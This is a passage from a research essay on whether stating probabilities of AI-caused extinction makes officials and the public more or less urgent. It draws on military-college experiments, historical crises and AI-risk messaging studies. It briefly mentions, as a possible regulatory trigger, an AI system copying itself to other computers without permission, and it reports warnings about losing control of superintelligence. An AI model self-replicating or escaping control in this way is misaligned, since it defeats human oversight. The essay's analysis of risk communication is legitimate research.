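If numbers do create this illusion, they could make officials more willing to take risks, make them react more strongly to both good and bad odds, or make them see less need to wait for more information. Friedman and colleagues tested all three predictions with 407 officials at two US military colleges and with members of the public online. Most of the officials were American officers at about the rank of colonel. The rest were foreign officers and civilians from bodies such as the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

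Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. In one version of the rescue, ISIS is holding three American aid workers, and analysts think they are in a compound in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, that if they were, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive, and that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians. Others read these chances as 65%, 80% and 35%. Everyone then rated their support for the raid and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

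The clearest result came from 199 officials at Air University, who read only this version of the rescue. Average support for the raid was lower with percentages than with words (4.52 versus 5.33), and support for waiting was higher (4.11 versus 3.14). Both differences are nearly medium-sized (d just under 0.5).

The 208 officials at the National War College read all three scenarios, each with optimistic, neutral or pessimistic odds. Their answers give much weaker support for the idea that percentages make officials cautious.

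| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support with percentages | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air University officials | Neutral rescue | −0.81 | Yes |
| War College officials | Neutral rescue | −0.92 | Yes |
| War College officials | All scenarios and odds | −0.10 | No |
| Online participants | Neutral rescue | −0.98 | Yes |
| Online participants | All scenarios and odds | −0.45 | Yes |

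Percentages clearly reduced the War College officials' support for the neutral rescue, but made no significant difference in the other eight of the nine combinations. Each combination had only about 35 officials per format, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. The average change across all nine can be estimated more precisely, and was probably between a fall of 0.4 points and a rise of 0.2. There is therefore little evidence that percentages reduce officials' support for risky action in general.

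Contrary to all three predictions, percentages did not increase support in any scenario, make good odds more persuasive, or make participants less willing to wait. This offers some reassurance to people who worry that p(doom) will impress officials too much. However, every version of the rescue scenario also stated that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. A number without that caveat might be more misleading.

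### Why the percentages may have made people cautious

Percentages may have made participants think harder about what could go wrong. Those who read percentages were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions, so the numbers do not seem to have confused them.

The percentages may also have changed the odds that participants had in mind. Friedman and colleagues took each percentage from the middle of the range that an official scale gives the word, so "unlikely" became 35%. But they also cite an earlier review in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%, "likely" 69% and "very likely" 85%. Someone who read the words this way would put the chance of finding and rescuing the hostages at 0.69 × 0.85, or 59%, with a 16% chance of hurting civilians. Someone given the percentages would get 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%, with a 35% chance of hurting civilians. The percentages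 describe a plainly worse mission, so a careful official should support it less.

This explanation depends on how officials interpret the words. Readers of climate reports took "unlikely" to mean about 33%. If officials read it the same way, there would be almost no difference in the risk to civilians. A better experiment would ask one group of officials what percentage each word means to them, then show those percentages to another group.

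### Acting and waiting when the risk is AI

In the rescue scenario, caution means not sending the soldiers. With AI, it depends on the decision the official faces. If a company needs permission to release a powerful new system, an official made cautious by the number refuses permission. If the company can release the system unless the government passes a law, the same caution may lead the official to want more evidence before supporting the law, which delays it.

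The probabilities also describe different things. In the rescue scenario, they were mostly about what would happen if the raid went ahead. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone is a reason for the government to intervene, but an official who reads only that number won't know whether a particular law would work or what it would cost.

A later experiment included a decision more like regulating AI. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, 223 officials at the National War College considered a rescue, a drone strike and restrictions on air travel in response to a reported terrorist plot that might not be real. Average support was 4.9 out of 7 for the rescue, 4.2 for the drone strike and 2.7 for the travel restrictions. The scenarios differed in many ways, but the low score for travel restrictions suggests officials can be reluctant to burden the public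 because of a threat that may not exist.

This experiment tested what officials want to know besides a probability. The scenarios varied how much reliable evidence the analysts had, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their estimate. Officials were most willing to wait when further investigation could change the estimate. When it couldn't, they still preferred to wait if the analysts disagreed. The experiment can't show whether giving a probability helps, because every scenario included one.

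| | New information could change the estimate | New information would not change it much |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

(The figures are average support for delay, from 1 to 7.)

Extinction from AI belongs in the top row, since public estimates run from near zero to 99%. If officials treat AI like these scenarios, that disagreement will make them want to wait, even if they doubt another year of research would settle anything. Explaining to them why experts disagree might therefore be more effective than defending a particular figure.

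Officials can act even when their advisers disagree about a probability. When Obama asked advisers in 2011 how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95% and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Asked why they differed, Morell explained that faulty intelligence on Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence, while the counterterrorism team had recently had a run of successes. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that Obama asked for more intelligence in the autumn of 2010 but ordered the raid the following spring because waiting had become less useful. The CIA had run out of ways to learn more, and bin Laden might leave.

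In 2007, President George W. Bush decided not to attack a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Analysts were almost certain that it was part of a weapons program, but they gave this conclusion "low confidence" because they had found no other parts of the program. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk. People who want governments to act on AI now therefore need to show that waiting is risky, which a probability of extinction alone doesn't do.

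When officials choose between ordinary programs, they may pay less attention to the quality of the evidence than to the size of the effect. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) found that policymakers were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend programs with large effects, while the evaluation method, sample size and statistical significance made little difference. If officials treat forecasts the same way, a 10% risk will get more attention than a 1% risk even when the evidence for the 1% is much better. The finding gives some support to critics who say that numbers make claims seem more authoritative than they are, although the study was about the effects of programs rather than the probability of disasters.

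### When officials supply the number themselves

Officials also produce probabilities, and in the 2017 experiments they did so less accurately with percentages than with words. Friedman and colleagues asked the War College officials and another online group 35 questions, such as the chance that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered with percentages and others chose from seven terms between "remote" and "almost certainly". Officials who used percentages had an average error score 14% worse than those who used words, mainly because their answers were more extreme. Their answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for officials who used words.

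Someone who is fairly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 95% when giving a percentage, but can easily settle on "very likely" when choosing from words. But the least accurate participants caused most of the problem. Among those who scored better than the median, percentages and words did not differ significantly. The comparison also depends on how researchers convert words into numbers, and other reasonable conversions cut the officials' gap to between 6% and 11%.

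*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) used a much larger sample of 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. They made 63,130 judgments, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

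Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. The larger study suggests that officials are overconfident whether they use words or percentages, though percentages may make some of them more so.

Officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they read was true. In one part of the study, half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs of statements, the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. An official asked only for the chance that AI kills everyone may likewise give a higher answer than one who has also considered how it might not happen.

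Before answering questions, some randomly chosen officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have done better by being less certain. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower scores mean more accurate forecasts). They would still have done better by answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25.

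Friedman advises officials to treat things they consider unlikely as closer to 40% likely than 10%. This rule doesn't apply to extinction, so it isn't a reason to raise Hubinger's 10% to 40%. Moving toward 50% was a good strategy in the survey because many questions had two opposite versions, and in general one of the two was true. Nobody has a reason to think that about half of all predicted extinctions happen. The study does give a reason to doubt any official who claims to be certain that AI is safe or that it will kill everyone.

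### Whether politicians reason like other people

Elected politicians have more experience of policy decisions than most citizens, but *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) found that incumbents in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone to common biases as other people. They were more likely to persist with a failing project because of what it had already cost, and more likely to favor a policy when the researchers described it as the status quo. The framing of a risk also strongly affected the politicians' choices. A politician with these habits would probably find it easier to continue an existing approach to AI than to introduce a new one, whatever the stated probability of disaster.

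Politicians may handle small probabilities slightly better than the public. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested Dutch members of parliament and found that they departed from expected-value reasoning in the ways prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. According to Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'*, MPs were also less likely than other people to give very small probabilities too much weight. An MP might then treat a 1% risk as closer to 1% than a member of the public would, which would make the figure less useful to campaigners trying to create urgency.

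Experiments on the public are only a rough guide to how officials will respond. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined 162 comparisons of how elites and ordinary people responded to the same experiment, and found a significant difference in only 19. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022) point out in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that the two groups may seem alike because most of the experiments hardly affected anyone. They kept 139 suitable comparisons, and only 30 of these showed a significant effect on elites. In 19 of those 30, the effect on the public was significantly different. That share is probably too high, because selecting cases with large effects on elites also selects cases where the two groups differ by chance.

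Officials share the public's insensitivity to scale. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked senior staff from 22 US government agencies how much they would spend on hypothetical programs. They measured sensitivity as an elasticity, which would be 1 if spending rose in proportion to impact. It was 0.33 for the officials and 0.21 for the public. At 0.33, a program with ten times the impact gets only about twice the money. Officials were even less sensitive to the number of people a program would reach. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* gives an elasticity of 0.24, so a program that reaches 100 times as many people gets about three times the money.

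Two simple aids helped. Showing officials two versions of a program side by side raised their elasticity by 0.26, and giving them the annual cost per person raised it by 0.20. Neither aid improved the decisions they later made without it. Toma and Bell did not vary the probability of a disaster, but a briefing on AI could easily use a side-by-side comparison of extinction and a smaller disaster.

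### "A fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

Historical cases include the context of real decisions that experiments mostly leave out, such as rivalries, deadlines and the fear of blame, but they can't show what would have happened with a different number. Four cases, from 1961 to 2025, differ in what decision-makers heard and in whether anyone had agreed beforehand how to respond.

In early 1961 the CIA was planning to land a force of Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, assessed the plan. In their report, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, they gave the operation "a fair chance of ultimate success". They also warned that success would depend on a sizable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that their assessment of the exiles as fighters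 relied on second- and third-hand reports. The report didn't put a number on "fair", but the general who led the assessment later said it had meant odds of about 30% (three to one against, in another account).

Other descriptions of the plan's chances referred to different outcomes. A chronology by the A-Mark Foundation records a CIA briefing on January 30 that rated the likelihood of success "very high", but only for holding the landing area long enough for the next stage. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, wrote that the force had "a good chance" of overthrowing Castro or at least starting a damaging civil war. By February, when Bissell told President Kennedy about the Joint Chiefs' "fair chance", "success" meant surviving, holding ground and attracting growing support. A listener could easily have combined these estimates into an impression that the plan would probably work.

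About 1,400 exiles landed in April, and Cuban forces defeated them within three days. "30%" would have been harder to mistake for encouragement than "fair chance", but the vague phrase was only one of many problems. The A-Mark Foundation's chronology shows that officials were already asking in February whether an uprising was likely and whether US troops would have to step in. The CIA later moved the landing to a different site, so the "fair chance" referred to a plan that nobody carried out. Kennedy also canceled some of the air strikes.

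Sherman Kent of the CIA had noticed the same problem ten years earlier. In 1951 his office reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". According to *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018), Kent took this to mean about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the report's wording, they gave estimates from 20% to 80%.

Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, proposed a short list of terms with fixed meanings. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10. Under these definitions, the Joint Chiefs would have had to tell Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion would probably not succeed. The CIA did not adopt the numbers at the time.

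Fixed terms can also weaken a warning. Kent's list used "almost certainly not" for a 7% chance, give or take about 5 points. An analyst using it who believed there was a 10% chance of AI killing everyone would have to write that this would almost certainly not happen. That is a fair description of a 10% chance, but few people would read it as a call to act. A plain percentage avoids this problem. It also avoids the problem with the Joint Chiefs' phrase, which made poor odds sound good.

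### Swine flu without odds

In early 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Scientists thought the strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic. The director of the Centers for Disease Control wrote of a "strong possibility" that it would spread widely the following winter. The warning became stronger as it moved up through the government. The health secretary told the White House budget director that there would be a major epidemic and passed on a projection of a million American deaths.

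Nobody had told President Gerald Ford how likely a pandemic was when he announced a plan in March to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. The government stopped the program in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that affected about one extra person per 100,000 vaccinated.

The outcome doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. If there had been a 10% chance of a million deaths, the expected loss would have been 100,000 lives, and a vaccine with rare side effects would have been well worth having ready. Ford couldn't make this calculation because he had a possible death toll but no probability. Officials could also have made the vaccine and stored it until the virus spread. Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine advisory panel, asked what evidence would justify moving from storing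 the vaccine to using it. The government never set such a test, so it had no agreed point at which to stop as the year went on without an outbreak.

This case fits the claim that numbers reduce urgency in one respect, since a frightening warning without a number produced a fast and very large response. Giving the risk as "a 5% chance" might have slowed that response, which might have been an improvement in this case. But Ford was also facing an election, and any president would have feared being blamed for a preventable pandemic.

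### One percent treated as certainty

In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, US officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney responded that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it as a certainty when deciding what to do. The head of the CIA soon flew to Pakistan to press its president about the scientists.

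Dick Cheney's one percent doctrine held that the government should respond to a 1% chance of a catastrophic threat as if it were a certainty. He used the figure to argue that the probability of such a threat hardly mattered, not to estimate it, so the doctrine is close to a policy of probability neglect. It gives a 1% risk a hundred times the weight that expected value does, while the prospect theory formula gives it about four times.

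Acting on small risks can be sensible when the response is minor, and a flight to Pakistan was minor compared with a nuclear attack. But the doctrine applies equally to drastic responses. If a government faces 100 separate threats with a 1% chance each, it should expect about one to be real, but under the doctrine it must respond fully to all of them. The doctrine can also justify contradictory policies when the response has risks of its own. Someone could use it to argue for a ban on AI because of a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, and someone else could use it to oppose the ban because of a 1% chance that a hostile country would then dominate the world.

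Suskind argued that the doctrine shaped much of the administration's later policy, including the invasion of Iraq in 2003. That link is uncertain. The administration's public case relied on a 2002 intelligence report that expressed "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing dangerous weapons programs, not on a small chance that it had them. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that it was unclear whether "high confidence" meant that the conclusion was very likely or that most analysts agreed with it.

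### An asteroid above 1%

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 meters wide, large enough to destroy a city. On January 27, 2025, the calculated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issued a formal notice. It had already decided to do so for any object wider than about 10 meters with an impact probability above 1%.

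The probability of impact rose to about 3% in February before falling close to zero within a week, which is a normal pattern. If astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 100 Earth-widths long, with Earth somewhere on it, and every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations might shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths with Earth still on it, which would raise the chance to about 3%. If further observations then leave Earth off the line, the chance falls to almost nothing. The rise therefore didn't mean that the astronomers had made a mistake or that a collision was becoming inevitable.

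Crossing the threshold led to a small response. The network informed the United Nations and space agencies, and astronomers tracked the asteroid with large telescopes, including the James Webb Space Telescope. Nobody ordered an evacuation or launched a spacecraft. Under the same agreed criteria, planning for an impact on the ground, which is more expensive, starts only when the probability exceeds 10% and the impact could come within 20 years.

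### Whether an agreed threshold makes the difference

These cases suggest that a number moves institutions when they have agreed beforehand what it will trigger.

| Decision | What decision-makers heard | Threshold agreed beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay of Pigs, 1961 | "A fair chance" | None | A failed invasion |
| Swine flu, 1976 | "A strong possibility", with no odds | None | Mass vaccination against a pandemic that never came |
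| Threats after September 11, 2001 | "One percent", as a principle rather than an estimate | None; Cheney set it during the crisis | Urgent action on an unmeasured risk |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4, 2025 | A calculated probability above 1% | 1% for a notice | A notice and more observations |

The idea is too broad, because governments acted in all four cases. They started an invasion and a national vaccination program without a threshold or even a real estimate. When Obama ordered the bin Laden raid, he had estimates of 60% and 95% but no agreed probability at which he would act.

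Because of the threshold, the asteroid's small probability led to a small response, and officials knew when to stand down. Without it, they would have had to argue about whether a 1% chance was worth mentioning, and some might have kept quiet to avoid a panic. Ford's officials had no agreed way to scale their response up or down, and Cheney's principle did not allow a partial response.

Four cases can't establish this, especially when they are famous partly because of how they turned out. Only one of them had a threshold, and it differed from the others in other ways too. Astronomers have an accepted method for calculating the odds, new observations arrive within days, and the first response costs very little. A fairer test would include cases in which institutions did nothing after a risk crossed an agreed threshold, and cases in which they handled similar risks well without a threshold.

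A government could decide today to start an inquiry if the chance of extinction from AI exceeded 1%, but it would then have to decide whose estimate to use. Hubinger's would trigger the inquiry at once, while the median superforecaster's 0.38% would not. Companies and campaigners would also have a reason to promote whichever forecaster suited them. A threshold based on something measurable, such as whether an AI system can copy itself to other computers without permission, would be easier to enforce. The government could then respond even if experts still disagreed about p(doom).

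## Experiments on messages about AI catastrophe

A search of the web and recent preprints found no experiment that compared the same AI warning with and without a probability. The search was short and excluded medical databases, so such an experiment may exist.

Researchers have instead varied what AI warnings are about, how frightening they are, and which arguments they use. These studies indicate roughly how much a single message can affect people, and one of them happened to include a probability in one message.

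### Headlines about extinction

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract the public from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias) or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in style.

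Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The third study reused measures from the first two with 4,800 new participants.

| Rating | Effect of existential-risk headlines in the first or second study | Effect in the third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
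| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

(Significance is after correction for the large number of hypotheses, 69 in all.)

Five alarming headlines raised people's ratings by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The third study also asked about existential harms on a ten-point scale, and those ratings rose by 0.31, which was no longer significant after correction. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which did not recur in the third. This fits the climate research, in which a new threat mostly did not reduce worry about the old one.

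Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. They also rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. This looks like another case of scope insensitivity, since existential harms would be much larger in scale.

Hoes and Gilardi point out a flaw in their capability question. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so a higher rating could mean that people thought catastrophe more probable or only that they thought AI more powerful. The researchers also asked participants to sign a petition, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. They did not vary whether a headline gave a probability, so the effects can be attributed only to the five headlines as a whole.

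### How much wording matters

Adding a number to a message is a small change, and small changes to AI messages may have little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about chatbot models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same text with the human-sounding language removed. Across 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, the analysis combining both technologies found evidence of no meaningful difference on 12 and was inconclusive on the other.

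Another 97 people read extracts from three articles on catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe. The evidence for the first change is very strong, because the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. The evidence for the second is weaker than it looks, because people answered different questions about testing before and after reading. Surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles made people more inclined to think humans could lose control of AI.

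The extract that Hou and colleagues print in their paper compares AI to nuclear weapons without giving a probability, and their experiment had no second version of the articles for comparison. They conclude that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. It is unclear whether a percentage counts as style or substance. "10%" gives information that the word "think" doesn't, so the failure of human-sounding language to change opinions is only weak evidence that numbers would fail too.

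### Fear, hope and individual victims

Frightening people and winning their support for regulation may call for different messages. In an Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One described only the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

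The fear article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences among the three articles were not significant. The hopeful article's readers also thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible.

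Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Because it used only one article for each tone, some other feature of the texts could also have made the difference. Still, the result agrees with research on fear appeals, which found that messages worked better if they said the recommended action would help. No two articles differed only in whether they stated a probability, so the study can't show whether stating one would have made the fear article more or less credible.

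In another student project, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read about one harm, such as deepfakes or chemical weapons designed with AI. Half of the texts followed a single victim, and the others used statistics to describe the scope of the problem. Every version increased concern, but the texts about a single victim increased it more.

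The difference was statistically significant but tiny (0.06 points on the scale of concern), like the identified-victim effect in charity research. The experiment's statistics described how widespread a harm was, not how likely, so the result is at most indirect evidence that putting a probability on a risk weakens a warning.

### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measures the effect of an event that lasted about an hour, a much longer message than a headline or an article. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. Attendees answered the same survey before and after, and the responses of 89 could be matched.

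Eighty-nine people estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of them did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the median is the midpoint of the range the middle person chose, so it can only move in jumps.

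The less people had heard about the subject beforehand, the more their estimates rose on average.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

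The groups had started with similar estimates, so newcomers were not just catching up with everyone else. They may have been hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already taken them into account. But the 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two people. Attendees also reported their prior familiarity only after the event, and some may have rated it lower once they had learned how much there was to know.

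Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterward 96% did, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone, and an audience with no interest in the subject might have been harder to persuade.

The study also had no control group, such as people who attended a talk on another topic and answered the same questions twice. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering again, or from wanting to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the results overstate the effect. The speaker and the moderator were the study's two authors. Kestin and Soares disclose their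 roles and most of these limits, and the survey was anonymous, but both had a stake in the evening going well.

The event provides almost no evidence about the effect of giving numbers, because everyone heard the same talk and saw the same probabilities in the survey. There, 5–20% was labeled "unlikely" and 20–40% "possible but unlikely".

### Extinction against other concerns

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement, which did not include a probability. A few days later Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. But 68% said that the negative effects of AI worried them at most "only a little bit"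 in daily life.

In this poll, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was about 15%. Two months earlier, when Rethink Priorities had offered words instead of percentages, an estimated 66% of Americans said extinction from AI was "not at all likely". If opinion was the same in both months, at least 16% of the public would have called extinction "not at all likely" when offered words and given it a chance of about 15% or more when asked for a percentage. People may not have meant their percentages literally, or may have used the phrase to dismiss the idea rather than to estimate its likelihood.

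Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked people to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other problems mattered more, particularly climate change. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Some people gave more than one reason. Many objected to comparing AI with risks such as nuclear war, as in the reply "It's not nuclear war bad".

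Giving a number would answer some of these objections better than others. "Within the next decade" addresses the objection that the danger is remote, and 10% at least conflicts with the view that there is none. Neither helps much with people who put climate change first. Rethink Priorities acknowledged that people don't always know why they hold an opinion, so answering their stated objection might not change their minds. It also recommended experiments on whether messages work better with or without the word "extinction".

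In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared extinction with nearer harms to learn how to mobilize the public for AI regulation. They tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four random messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

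Messages about jobs scored highest on average, with messages about children a close second and messages about existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of their own death and can't relate extinction to anything in their lives, but they concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI.

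Forced choices help separate messages that people would otherwise all rate highly, but they show only the messages' relative strength. Whatever a theme's rank, it might persuade many people to sign a petition or hardly anyone, and participants in the study didn't have to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

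Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One odd message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and poor wording could have done the same for existential risk. The messages varied in theme and in tactic, such as telling a story or appealing to consensus. The analysis did not compare messages with and without a probability, so it can't show whether including a figure like "10%" would have raised extinction from last place.

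Hoes and Gilardi's results with headlines are compatible with these rankings. A warning about extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous and still be a poor way to get them to act. Similarly, many voters who expect extinction don't rank AI among their top two issues.

### The argument that quoted experts

The closest thing to a test of a number's effect is an informal survey by the research group AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again. One argument was a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to producing music.

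In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate started at 24% (the median was 11%) and rose by about 1.3%, presumably percentage points. Some answers made little sense. For example, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The music argument was rated the third most compelling of the eleven but was among the worst at raising estimates.

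In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the earlier round had 40 people and participants were not randomly assigned between rounds. Still, the result suggests that an experiment on a warning without counterarguments will overstate the warning's effect in a public debate, where somebody usually replies.

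The way people gave their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People who used the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to land on the same spot twice. Those with buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because options such as "below 1%" made a low answer seem acceptable. An average change of 1.3 points is small compared with these effects.

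The only argument that quoted a probability did the worst of all. The argument was that the people best placed to judge, such as AI researchers and forecasters, assign a substantial probability to extinction or similar disempowerment. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives "0.4% to 5%" as an example, while a reader who commented on the survey quoted it as 5%. The other nine arguments explain how AI might become dangerous and give no probabilities.

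The same reader suggested anchoring as an explanation. Most people had started above 5%, so the experts' figure pulled their estimates down. Someone who began at the average of 24% and moved a tenth of the way toward 5% would drop by about two percentage points, more than enough to cancel the average gain from the other arguments.

That explanation is plausible but untested. If the 500 people were split evenly, only about 45 read the expert argument, so it could have come last by chance. Readers may also distrust experts, or be less persuaded by a list of people who hold a view than by a reason to hold it. The number may also have weakened the warning, as King would predict. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody read the expert argument without the number.

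A better experiment could use three versions of that argument: one with only the claim that experts give extinction "substantial credence", one that adds a figure of 5%, and one that adds 30%. If any number reduces urgency, people shown either figure should be less concerned than people shown only the words. If people anchor on the figure, 5% should lower most estimates of the risk and 30% should raise them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* proposed a similar test that would quote individual experts with more extreme views, such as Hinton or Musk.

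Researchers know a fair amount about what AI warnings do but still very little about what a number adds. Warnings modestly raise concern about catastrophe, and the Harvard event suggests that the average effect is largest for people new to the subject. The one figure tested was associated with lower estimates, but it was also lower than what most people already believed. Hubinger's 10% is close to the survey's median of 11%, so anchoring alone would hardly have moved the typical respondent.

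## What happened when a ten percent estimate went public in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger then backed him publicly and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

Axios reports that Hubinger also admitted in his statement that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which may have alarmed people as much as the percentage did. Two more of the company's safety researchers supported Coxon, and one, Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". In the same week Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust, and that most people could then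 die. "I expect" implies a probability above 50%, but Christiano didn't give a figure. When Reuters summarized the warnings two weeks later, it quoted Hubinger's 10%.

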